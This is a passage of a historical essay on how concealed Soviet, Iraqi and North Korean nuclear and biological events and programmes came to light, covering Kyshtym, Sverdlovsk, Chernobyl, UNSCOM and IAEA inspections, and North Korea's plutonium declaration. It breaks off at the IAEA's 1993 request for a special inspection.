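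Ecologists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States repeated the exercise with more than 150 Soviet papers. Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1979), in *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, cited Tumerman's drive as well as the papers. The following year they published the work in *Science* under almost the same title, concluding that the literature appeared to confirm a large contaminated zone from an accident in the winter of 1957–58. Their date was only a few months off, but the size of the release was harder to estimate. One reconstruction from the open literature put it at 1,850 PBq or more, while later estimates support 740 PBq.

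Other American experts remained unconvinced. In *Science* in 1979, William Stratton and colleagues thought a steam explosion in one tank "not inconceivable" but most improbable, according to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019). Soran and Stillman of Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, accepted in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (1982) that the land was contaminated but denied that a waste accident had caused it. They assumed that Mayak worked much like Hanford, the American plutonium plant, and looked for what would have gone wrong there over time.

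Soran and Stillman mainly suspected cooling water as the source of the contamination. Hanford's reactors discharged theirs into the Columbia River, which carries about 121,000 cubic feet of water per second. The Techa, the river at Mayak, carries roughly 100, so the same practice there would have left far more radioactivity on the banks. They also suggested that acid fumes from the plant's chimney could have killed the vegetation, which might explain why Tumerman saw none.

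They were right about the river, since Mayak discharged more than 100 PBq into the Techa between 1949 and 1956, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. But acid rain does not explain why the government demolished villages and told motorists not to stop. The comparison with Hanford also failed, because Mayak extracted plutonium with an acetate-based process that Western plants did not use, and the acetates left in the tank fueled the explosion.

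The CIA had known about the accident since 1959, according to Anna Gyorgy, an American campaigner against nuclear power who obtained agency files through a freedom of information request. She concluded that it had kept quiet to protect the young American nuclear industry, though an intelligence agency would also keep such a report secret to protect its source. By November 1977 the accusation had reached newspapers in New Zealand, where The Press's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* (1977) also reported that the Russians denied Medvedev's account.

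The Soviet authorities acknowledged the accident in 1989, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers. Medvedev's article, if it counts as the first signal, came 19 years after the explosion. The newspaper reports of 1958 and 1959 were too vague for anyone to check.

### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

Western newspapers reported an anthrax epidemic in Sverdlovsk in early 1980. Later that year Soviet medical and veterinary journals attributed the epidemic to people eating meat from infected animals or touching the animals. In 1988 two Soviet doctors brought figures to the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 of the gut and 17 of the skin. All 64 deaths were among the gut cases.

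The state concealed the deaths by reclassifying them: it reported nearly the right number but gave a false cause that had nothing to do with the weapons treaty.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking for years to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. After the 1988 meetings, he and three colleagues thought the Soviet doctors had made a plausible case that needed more evidence (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). Their reaction was reasonable, since anthrax had circulated among the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it in the spring of 1979. Officials had also burned uninspected meat at checkpoints that year and put up posters warning against it. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records that might have contradicted the officials.

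Local pathologists in Sverdlovsk still had notes and preserved tissue from 42 autopsies, which the authorities had not confiscated, and they published their findings in 1993. People who catch anthrax from food should have the worst damage in the gut. According to the summary in *Does Bacillus anthracis Lethal Toxin Directly Depress Myocardial Function?*, the Sverdlovsk victims had extensive bacteria and bleeding in the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. Lymph carries inhaled spores to those nodes. In *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993), Meselson presented this as evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores.

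### Where the victims were on 2 April

The autopsies could not show where the spores had come from, so in 1992 and 1993 Meselson and colleagues went to the city to find out. They started with a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes and hospital lists, and interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

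Most of the patients lived or worked in the south of the city, but nine did neither. Interviews showed that five of these had attended classes for army reservists at a base called Compound 32 in the first week of April. The classes began at 8:30 on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. If they caught anthrax at the base, they must have caught it during the day that week. The first known victim fell ill on 4 April.

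The researchers then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day. They assumed that workers had been at their workplaces, reservists at the base, and pensioners and people on holiday at home. Fifty-seven of these locations fell in a strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19, the military microbiology laboratory, to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Outside the city, animals had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 km from the laboratory.

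The line ran from north-north-west to south-south-east, so the wind must have blown that way. The airport's weather reports were publicly available in an archive in Colorado. Between the reservists' first class and the first illness, the wind matched the line only on 2 April, from 4:00 to 19:00. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the reports showed a wind in that direction.

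The map also gave a rough idea of how much had escaped. About 2% of the workers in a factory's pipe shop, 2.8 km from the laboratory, had died. The US Defense Department put the dose that would kill half the people exposed at 8,000 inhaled spores or more. On a normal distribution, a death rate of 2% lies 2.05 standard deviations below a rate of 50%. Results from monkeys suggested that each tenfold cut in the dose lowers the death rate by 0.7 standard deviations. The dose in the pipe shop was therefore 2.05 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9, powers of ten below 8,000, which is about nine spores. According to the researchers' model of the cloud, a worker there inhaled about two of every billion spores released, so some 4 billion had escaped, weighing a few milligrams. More pessimistic assumptions gave 150 times as many, or nearly a gram.

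One objection was that a leak from Compound 19 should have killed far more people right beside it. Meselson and colleagues replied that the cloud thinned as it travelled but also widened, so it reached more people. In their model, the concentration along the centre of the cloud fell 40-fold between 0.3 and 3 km downwind, but the total across its width fell only fourfold. They could not explain why no one under 24 fell ill from inhaling the spores. They also had no interviews from inside Compound 19.

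A map also could not show what the laboratory was making. Its officials said they had been developing a vaccine and knew of no leak. Alibekov, the Biopreparat defector, told the American documentary series Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. His account was probably second-hand, since the laboratory belonged to the military rather than Biopreparat, but it is consistent with a release on a single day.

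Later researchers recovered the bacterium's DNA from the preserved tissue. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* found it consistent with reports that the Soviet weapon strain came from a rodent caught in the city of Kirov in the 1950s. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reported sequencing of samples from two victims. Only 1.2% of the DNA came from the bacterium, but it covered 99% of the bacterium's genome. The researchers found no engineered genes and no mutations for antibiotic resistance. A natural strain would be as consistent with contaminated meat as with a weapons leak, so the case against the laboratory still depends mainly on the wind direction and the locations of the victims.

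The death toll is less certain. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who spoke of about 105 deaths and an article that put the toll as high as 1,000. Meselson and colleagues thought their list of 68 might include most or all of the dead, because the other sources matched it well.

Press reports gave the first signal of the Sverdlovsk outbreak within a year. Confirmation took 13 years, counting Yeltsin's remark in May 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak, or 15 years, counting only the published map.

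### The alarm at Forsmark

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat the next day but did not tell other countries about the accident. The radioactive cloud reached the Nordic countries late on 27 April, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Contamination and Radiation Exposure, Evaluation and Measures in the Nordic Countries* (1996), and rain washed some of it out over Sweden.

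On Monday morning, 28 April, workers' shoes set off the radiation monitors at the gate of Forsmark, a nuclear power station on the Swedish coast more than 1,000 km from Chernobyl. The monitors were there to catch contamination from Forsmark itself, and people there at first suspected a leak at their own plant (Geological Survey of Sweden, *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*). The managers sent about 800 people to an assembly point 10 km away (Kyiv Post, *The discovery*). The regulator heard about the readings around 10 a.m. (Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, *Chernobyl its impact on Sweden*, 1986).

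The ground outside the Forsmark plant was contaminated too. Within hours, other places along the Swedish east coast reported raised radiation levels, which ruled out a leak at Forsmark. Jensen and Lindhe report in *Monitoring the fallout* that Sweden's defence research institute also ruled out a nuclear test in the atmosphere. The wind had been blowing from the south-east, so the cloud had probably come from the Soviet Union. That evening, about 12 hours after the first alarm and less than three days after the explosion, the Soviet news agency TASS announced in four short sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl.

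### The design fault behind the explosion

Fallout showed that a reactor had failed but not why. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting at the IAEA in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking safety rules during a test. The agency's advisory group on nuclear safety, INSAG, largely adopted this account in its first report.

INSAG-7, the revised report the group published in 1992, put much more weight on the reactor's design. Water in this type of reactor absorbs neutrons, so the chain reaction sped up when the water boiled away. The control rods, which should stop the reaction, had graphite sections attached below them. When operators lowered fully raised rods, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power there.

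Soviet engineers had measured this effect in 1983, when they started up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers told other plants, but nobody fixed the rods, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger. INSAG also withdrew some of the charges against the operators. In its first report it had said they broke a ban on running the reactor for long at low power, but no such ban had existed. In the revised report it still criticised them for departing from the test plan and running with too few rods in the core.

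The corrected explanation came more than six years after the accident and nine years after the measurement at Ignalina. Foreign instruments did not help, because the evidence was in Soviet design documents and test results.

### Why the delays differed

Distance and wind account for much of the difference in how long the secrets lasted. The Kyshtym cloud fell to the ground within 350 km, deep inside the country. At Sverdlovsk less than a gram of spores escaped, and the farthest known deaths were of sheep 50 km away. Chernobyl deposited about 10 PBq of caesium-137 on the Nordic countries alone. If the wind had blown east that weekend, the Soviet government could probably have stayed silent for longer, though not for 32 years, as it did after Kyshtym, because the release was so large.

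Sweden also had instruments running in 1986. Nobody abroad had gate monitors like Forsmark's at the time of the Kyshtym accident in 1957, and fallout from bomb tests would have made a small amount of extra radioactivity hard to notice, so the Copenhagen newspaper that blamed weapons tests in 1958 had made a sensible guess. No country had instruments that would have recognised anthrax spores in the air in 1979, and the release could be detected only from the victims' lungs.

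People also differed in how ready they were to believe the evidence. Medvedev asked nuclear experts to accept that stored waste could explode, at a time when the United States kept its own in tanks at Hanford. Soran and Stillman acknowledged that his claims were highly relevant to American waste disposal. Critics could attack his mistakes about the date and the cause, and the journals that supported his account took years to analyse. Forsmark's managers had an alarm that seemed to concern their own reactors, rather than a witness they had to trust, so they acted within hours. Other stations could repeat the measurement the same day.

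### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

After Chernobyl, states agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and expanded their monitoring networks. In late September and early October 2017, stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. The IAEA asked the networks for their results. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* reports that the readings ranged from 0.8 microbecquerels to 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air. The highest was about 180,000 times the lowest, a large enough difference to help locate the source.

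*Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* reports that wind models traced the cloud to the southern Urals and put the release at about 250 terabecquerels (0.25 PBq). That is about 300 times less than the cloud that drifted from Kyshtym. A damaged reactor would have released many other isotopes, so the near absence of anything but ruthenium pointed to a plant that reprocesses spent fuel. The cloud also contained traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days, compared with 372 days for ruthenium-106. In a year, ruthenium-103 falls about 600-fold while ruthenium-106 only halves, so fuel that still contained both had left its reactor fairly recently.

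Mayak, the plant where the tank exploded in 1957, is in the southern Urals. Russian authorities have repeatedly denied that the plant was involved in the release, and no state has taken responsibility. The 1986 convention requires a state to report a release that could matter for radiological safety in another country. The levels measured over most of Europe were very low, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to report the release even if Mayak was the source.

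## Iraq's undeclared weapons work before 1991

Iraq worked on a secret nuclear weapons programme from 1982 until the Gulf War of 1991. Throughout that time, IAEA inspectors visited its main research centre and found the declared material in order, and no foreign monitoring station detected the programme. The inspectors learned what they had missed only after Iraq lost the war and the UN Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere. Iraq also hid a biological weapons programme until 1995. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had, partly because inspectors had never been able to reconcile Iraq's accounts of them.

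### Declared material at declared sites

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and must declare all their nuclear material so that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check it. At the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, Iraq declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which inspectors visited twice a year. Thorne (1992), who led one of the inspection teams after the Gulf War, reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the declared areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site.

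The inspectors could not normally enter other buildings, even ones next door to those they checked. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), written for the US Congress, this made a declared site a good place to hide secret work. That work could share staff, guards and power with the legitimate work. Iraq developed its first enrichment equipment at Tuwaitha.

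The IAEA had the right to ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but only if it had specific grounds for suspecting that site. Davis and Kay (1992), who both served as inspectors in Iraq in 1991, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the agency had never used this right and that no NPT member had asked it to do so in Iraq. The agency assumed that national intelligence services would find any secret plants, but its policy was not to work with those services, so it would probably have turned down their information. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, counts only two special inspections since, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and thinks the agency avoids them because a refusal could start a major crisis.

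From 1988, Iraq also secretly produced plutonium in its declared Soviet-built reactor, which the inspectors visited. Davis and Kay put the total at about 6 g, half of it from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. That was far too little for a bomb, so it mattered mainly as proof that Iraq was willing to misuse a safeguarded reactor.

### Why satellites and bombers missed most of it

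Iraqi officials told the inspectors that they decided to start a secret nuclear programme after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. From 1982 Iraq worked on uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. It tried gas centrifuges and several other methods but put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation. Davis and Kay estimate that the programme cost $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

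The United States had used electromagnetic separation for its first atomic bombs and then abandoned it as too slow and expensive. Intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all overlooked the possibility that another country might choose it. Some experts still found it hard to believe that Iraq had done so after the inspectors had seen the first evidence. Export controls did not help much because they did not cover the equipment. Iraq ordered large iron parts from European foundries in a rough shape that did not reveal their purpose, then finished them at home.

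The main uranium enrichment plant was at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad. It had no air defences or rings of fences to mark it as important, because the army had closed off the whole surrounding area. Iraq said the plant made transformers. Such plants give off a lot of heat, which satellites might have detected, but only 8 of the 70 planned machines were running when the war began. At full capacity Tarmiya could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, though Davis and Kay could not say whether Iraq would have reached that capacity.

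During the war, American planners listed Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. Early in the war, a plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it, which persuaded the planners that the building was important. Large air raids destroyed Tarmiya and a second plant at Ash Sharqat, built to the same design.

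Two centrifuge sites near Baghdad escaped the bombing, according to the CIA's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination During the Persian Gulf*. President George Bush had claimed that the air strikes put Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, out of the nuclear bomb business for a long time. By autumn 1991 it was clear that large parts of Iraq's nuclear programme had escaped both bombs and detection, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*.

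### Hostages, a defector and a convoy

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq held Western hostages near some of its nuclear sites and released them that December. A US official later said that particles from the hostages' clothing had pointed to electromagnetic enrichment. Analysts did not consider the particle evidence conclusive until they had more direct information.

An Iraqi electrical engineer who fled in May 1991 told American officials about a huge electromagnetic project to enrich uranium. News of his defection soon leaked, and officials told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that they were unhappy about the leak because Saddam might now put his remaining nuclear scientists under surveillance. The engineer's account of the sites was largely correct, but his reported claim that Iraq had already made 40 kg of highly enriched uranium was not. According to US officials, he had no first-hand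 knowledge of the output. In July the inspectors put the maximum output at 3 kg. Iraq declared about 600 g from Tarmiya with an average enrichment of 4%, far too low for a weapon.

The Security Council's ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare everything connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On 18 April 1991 Iraq replied that it had nothing to declare, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Nine days later, after the agency asked for clarification, Iraq listed some nuclear material and facilities.

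The first inspection team arrived on 14 May. At Tuwaitha it found that Iraqis had emptied some of the bombed buildings, wrecked them further and scattered rubble from elsewhere to cover the traces. The team also noticed that Tarmiya had a far larger electricity supply than a transformer factory would need. Veterans of the American wartime programme then studied the team's photographs of the buildings.

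Reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and driving them away as soon as the first inspection team had left. On 23 June inspectors went to the military camp where the equipment had gone, but guards kept them out for three days, and the camp was empty when they got in.

On 28 June the inspectors arrived without warning at another camp, near Fallujah. The guards again refused to let them inspect it but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other members of the team drove round the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed parts of the enrichment machines on the trucks. Iraqi security men fired at the photographers and searched them, but they kept the film. When the inspectors asked to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one and gave them two days to examine it.

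On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had an enrichment programme. It also disclosed nearly 400 t of natural uranium that it had never reported, some imported and some a by-product of Iraqi fertiliser production. The IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement on 18 July.

Laboratory tests helped disprove Iraq's remaining cover stories. During the first eight inspections, inspectors collected 464 samples of dust, soil, plants, building materials and other non-nuclear material. Some contained uranium whose mix of isotopes matched nothing Iraq had declared and would not have come from a commercial enrichment plant.

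Iraq still denied that it had worked on a nuclear weapon. In September 1991 a 45-member team led by David Kay looked for the programme's records, which Iraq had been moving since the inspections began. At dawn on 23 September the team searched a building in Baghdad and found reports on bomb design. The next day it found personnel and purchasing records in buildings across the street from hotels that inspectors had been using for months.

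Security forces held the team in the car park for four days. Some inspectors hid papers in their clothing, while others read documents to headquarters over the telephone. Eventually both sides agreed to copy the documents, and about 70,000 pages went to the IAEA in Vienna for translation.

In October Iraq admitted that it had researched nuclear weapons and had built a site called Al Atheer for that purpose. According to passages of a later IAEA report reproduced by FAS, Iraq continued to lie about where it had developed its centrifuges.

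Going by the start date the Iraqis gave, the enrichment programme stayed hidden for about nine years. The first signal, from either the hostages' clothing or the engineer, came only months before the programme was confirmed. The press had speculated for years, but Thorne writes that this speculation contained no hard information. Inspectors learned from intelligence where to look, but they could follow it up only because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council could keep sanctions in place until Iraq cooperated.

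### The missing growth medium

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to search Iraq for biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. In 1991 Iraq told UNSCOM that it had done a small amount of military research on biological agents but had not produced weapons. As with the Soviet programme, inspectors could not tell from stocks of the organisms whether this was true.

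UNSCOM counted growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which microbes grow, because Iraq had to buy it in bulk. Hospitals also use it to diagnose infections, but only in small amounts. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 t in 1988. UNSCOM could account for about 22 t, so about 17 t were missing.

Iraq said that the growth medium was for hospitals and that some had disappeared in riots after the war. But its hospitals used less than 0.2 t a year, so the missing amount would have lasted them 85 years, and the medium normally keeps for only a few years. Much of the medium had also arrived in large drums, while hospitals usually buy small packs.

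The calculation was convincing because it did not depend on Iraqi import figures, and because the gap was far too large for uncertainty about hospital use to explain. UNSCOM reported the gap to the Security Council in April 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk but denied putting either into weapons.

Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. He had run the ministry that supervised Iraq's weapons programmes in the late 1980s. Iraq, presumably expecting him to talk, quickly admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also took inspectors to a farm that held more than half a million pages of documents and claimed that Kamel had hidden them.

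The defection also led to new admissions about the nuclear programme. After invading Kuwait, Iraq launched a "crash programme" to make a weapon from the highly enriched uranium that the IAEA had been inspecting, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq intended to take the uranium after the routine inspection of November 1990, which would have given it months before the next visit. The war stopped the plan. The IAEA concluded in 1995 that, if Iraq had solved the technical problems, the plan could have given it enough material for a bomb sooner than its own enrichment plants.

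About four years after Iraq's first false declaration, UNSCOM got it to admit that it had produced biological agents. The missing growth medium showed that Iraq's account was false, but not what Iraq had done with the agents. Iraq disclosed that only after Kamel had fled.

### How unexplained gaps became hidden weapons

Iraq's new account was also hard to verify. In the summer of 1991, Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons and much of the paperwork. UNSCOM could dig up fragments of bombs and warheads, but it could not determine how much anthrax Iraq had poured into the ground.

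UNSCOM's final report of January 1999, which the Parliament of Australia summarised, left open many of its material balances for Iraq's biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax, but UNSCOM estimated that it could have made about three times as much before the Gulf War. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, cited UNSCOM's estimate of 25,000 litres when he presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council. The estimate did not cover how much Iraq still had.

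A second gap concerned chemical bombs. Iraq declared that it used 19,500 of them between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections that resumed in late 2002, calculated that the other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 t of chemical agent. In February 2003 he warned the Security Council not to conclude that this agent existed, though he could not rule it out.

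The nuclear accounts had far fewer gaps. The IAEA (2002) found Iraq's declaration for the years up to 1998 consistent with its own findings. The agency's main open question was what had happened since inspectors left that year. In January 2003 it reported that it had accounted for all the nuclear material significant to the old weapons programme, according to the text republished by the Acronym Institute. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, writes that the agency was then able to document thoroughly that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind.

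The US government argued that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to import were for centrifuges. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), American intelligence knew enough before the 2003 invasion to seriously doubt this. Three senior Iraqi nuclear scientists said after the invasion that Iraq had made no effort to use the tubes in centrifuges, and American investigators found nothing to contradict them.

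After the invasion in March 2003, the United States, Britain and Australia sent more than a thousand people to look for the weapons. Kay, who had led the team in the car park, was the first head of their organisation, the Iraq Survey Group. In January 2004 he told the US Senate that "we were almost all wrong". The group concluded in its main report, published that October, that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found a small number of old chemical shells but no stockpiles, and no biological weapons.

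The group also explained part of the gap in Iraq's account of its anthrax. In 1991 Iraqi scientists had dumped deactivated anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and had been too frightened to tell the regime, so Iraq could not explain what had happened to it.

Kamel's defection contributed to both the discovery and the later mistake. Before the war, American officials cited the defection as a warning that inspectors could miss a large programme. But in August 1995 Kamel had told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons. Notes of the interview became public shortly before the invasion. He may have had reasons to mislead the inspectors, but his statement agreed with what the survey group later found.

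The American and British governments had other grounds for suspicion, including informants and Iraq's years of lying to inspectors. The lying made the gaps in Iraq's accounts look worse than they were. A gap proves that at least one figure is wrong or missing, but not which one, or whether the missing material still exists. The more likely a gap would be without hidden stocks, the weaker it is as evidence of them.

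Iraq's accounts would almost certainly have had gaps in 2003 if it had kept weapons (a probability of, say, 95%), and gaps would have been nearly as likely if it had secretly destroyed the weapons along with the records (say 90%). Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should therefore have raised the chance of hidden weapons only to 51% after seeing the gaps. The 17 t of missing growth medium was stronger evidence of concealment, because hospital use could hardly explain it. If hospital use would leave such a gap only once in a hundred cases, the same reasoning raises the chance of a concealed use from 50% to 99%.

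Physical samples can mislead too. One scientist from an American national laboratory carried tiny particles of nuclear material from his workplace to several Iraqi sites, where other people unknowingly collected them as evidence. The inspectors then took more care to avoid contamination and sealed each sample in two bags.

### Environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA began to review its safeguards in 1991, and in 1993 it started Programme 93+2, which tested the sampling methods used in Iraq in countries that volunteered. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth about 10 cm square, a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium, and the IAEA compares the results with the country's declaration. Laboratories can also tell when plutonium was separated, which is how the agency came to doubt North Korea's 1992 declaration.

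Sampling works best inside or next to a suspect site. Finding an unknown plant from a distance is much harder because wind and water dilute the traces. In Iraq, the agency regularly sampled water, sediment, plants and animals at 50 places along the rivers, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that a network of air monitors to search for secret plants would be very expensive.

The agency also needed wider rights of access, which most governments would have to grant separately. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards. The state has to describe every building on its nuclear sites and report other activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also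 visit some places elsewhere in the country to take samples. These rights would have let inspectors into the three quarters of Tuwaitha that they never saw. Tarmiya was not a declared site, so they would still have needed a reason to go there.

Joining the protocol is voluntary, and countries signed up slowly. At the end of 2006, 75 states had it in force alongside full safeguards. The IAEA could conclude for only 32 of them that it saw no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities, according to its statement for that year, published by the Acronym Institute. By 2023 the protocol was in force with 140 states, Carl Robichaud wrote in the magazine Asterisk. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021.

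## North Korea's plutonium declaration of 1992

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material. The list included about 90 g of plutonium, which officials said they had extracted from spent reactor fuel in a single run of their separation plant in the spring of 1990. The agency had just learned in Iraq how much it could discover by analysing dust, and from July its findings contradicted North Korea's account. This is probably the clearest case of measurements refuting a state's declared number. But nobody outside North Korea has established the true amount. Estimates range from little more than the declared amount to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

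North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have accepted inspections within 18 months. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) reports that it accepted them nearly five years late. By then its small reactor at Yongbyon, north of the capital, had been running since 1986. The nearby separation plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory, was unfinished but already 180 m long and six storeys high.

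According to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), North Korean officials said the declared plutonium came from damaged fuel rods that had contained about 130 g. They said they had recovered 90 g and lost 40 g in the waste and equipment, a high but possible loss for a new plant. These figures imply about 70 damaged rods, out of nearly 8,000 in the reactor. If the account was true, nearly all the fuel loaded in 1986 was still in the core.

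### How separated plutonium shows its age

Spent fuel contains several isotopes of plutonium, forms of the element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Americium is a different element, so the chemical process that extracts the plutonium leaves the americium behind. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, and the amount then grows at a known rate.

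If R is the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 in a sample, the time since separation in years is

t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

The formula leaves out the decay of the americium, which has a half-life of more than 400 years. A ratio of 0.05 gives an age of about one year, and a ratio of 0.10 gives about two. Albright's calculation uses an older half-life of 13.2 years for plutonium-241. That shortens every age by about 8%, so two years become 1.8, but samples of different ages can still be told apart.

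Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes (sealed cabinets where workers handled the purified plutonium) and sent the swipes to laboratories in IAEA member countries. The method can detect a few femtograms (10^-15 g) of plutonium. The IAEA's results were consistent with plutonium separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

If each campaign took place in spring and a laboratory analysed the swipes in the summer of 1992, plutonium from 1989 would have a ratio of 0.171, plutonium from 1990 a ratio of 0.115 and plutonium from 1991 a ratio of 0.062. An equal mixture of the 1989 and 1991 material would have a ratio of 0.114, almost exactly the ratio expected from North Korea's account. One swipe that agreed with the declaration would therefore have proved little. Swipes with clearly different ages are much stronger evidence, because plutonium from a single campaign would all be the same age.

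The method assumes that the plutonium contained no americium at the start. Any left in it would make the plutonium look older than it was, which might explain a false date of 1989 but not one of 1991. The operators had also cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which in theory could have removed one element more thoroughly than the other and shifted the ages in either direction. The IAEA also sampled nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and found the same kind of inconsistency.

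### Waste that did not match the product

The second piece of evidence was the share of plutonium-240. Neutrons in a reactor turn uranium into plutonium-239 and then turn some of that into plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel is irradiated. Chemical separation does not change the mix of plutonium isotopes, so if the declared plutonium and the declared waste came from the same rods, the plutonium in both should have had the same mix.

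The share of plutonium-240 in several waste samples and in the glove boxes differed from the share in the separated plutonium. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, and had therefore contained more plutonium.

Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in April 1993 that the plutonium and the waste were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The waste implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared, and the plutonium implied that it had waste it had not shown.

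North Korea replied that its scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium from research reactor fuel in a 1975 experiment, and that waste from this experiment had mixed with the newer waste. It also said that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the fuel was irradiated. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements in the glove boxes. North Korea produced few of the operating records that would have supported its account.

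The samples came from material North Korea had presented or rooms it had opened. Its technicians had to improvise a way to reach the most radioactive waste, and officials said some received excessive doses of radiation doing so. The North Koreans probably did not realise how much the laboratories could learn from the samples.

### The hidden waste sites

A few kilograms of plutonium are easy to hide because they take up no more room than a fist. Blix told the Council that separating 1 kg leaves about 200 m³ of waste. The declared 90 g would have left about 18 m³, while 10 kg would have left 2,000 m³, most of an Olympic swimming pool. If inspectors could find and sample the waste, they could therefore estimate how much plutonium North Korea had made.

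In the autumn of 1992, the United States gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste storage sites. One had round and square holes in a concrete structure, the usual layout at research reactors supplied by the Soviet Union. There was a similar site at Tuwaitha in Iraq. In later pictures, the Korean site was covered with earth, trees and shrubs, and the road to it was gone. The nearby waste site that North Korea had declared was new and hardly used.

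The other was a building about 150 m from the separation plant. Early pictures showed two storeys and a pair of trenches running towards the plant, which suggested pipes. Someone later piled earth around the lower storey, leaving only the upper one visible. Two IAEA officials had accepted North Korea's invitation to see any site they liked and visited the building on 14 September, before the agency received the pictures. They saw a one-storey building containing military equipment and had no instruments that could detect a basement.

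### A demand for a special inspection

From late November 1992 the IAEA asked to visit both places and take samples, at first relying on the same invitation. North Korea refused because the sites were military and because the agency was using another country's intelligence. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which the agency had never demanded at an undeclared site.

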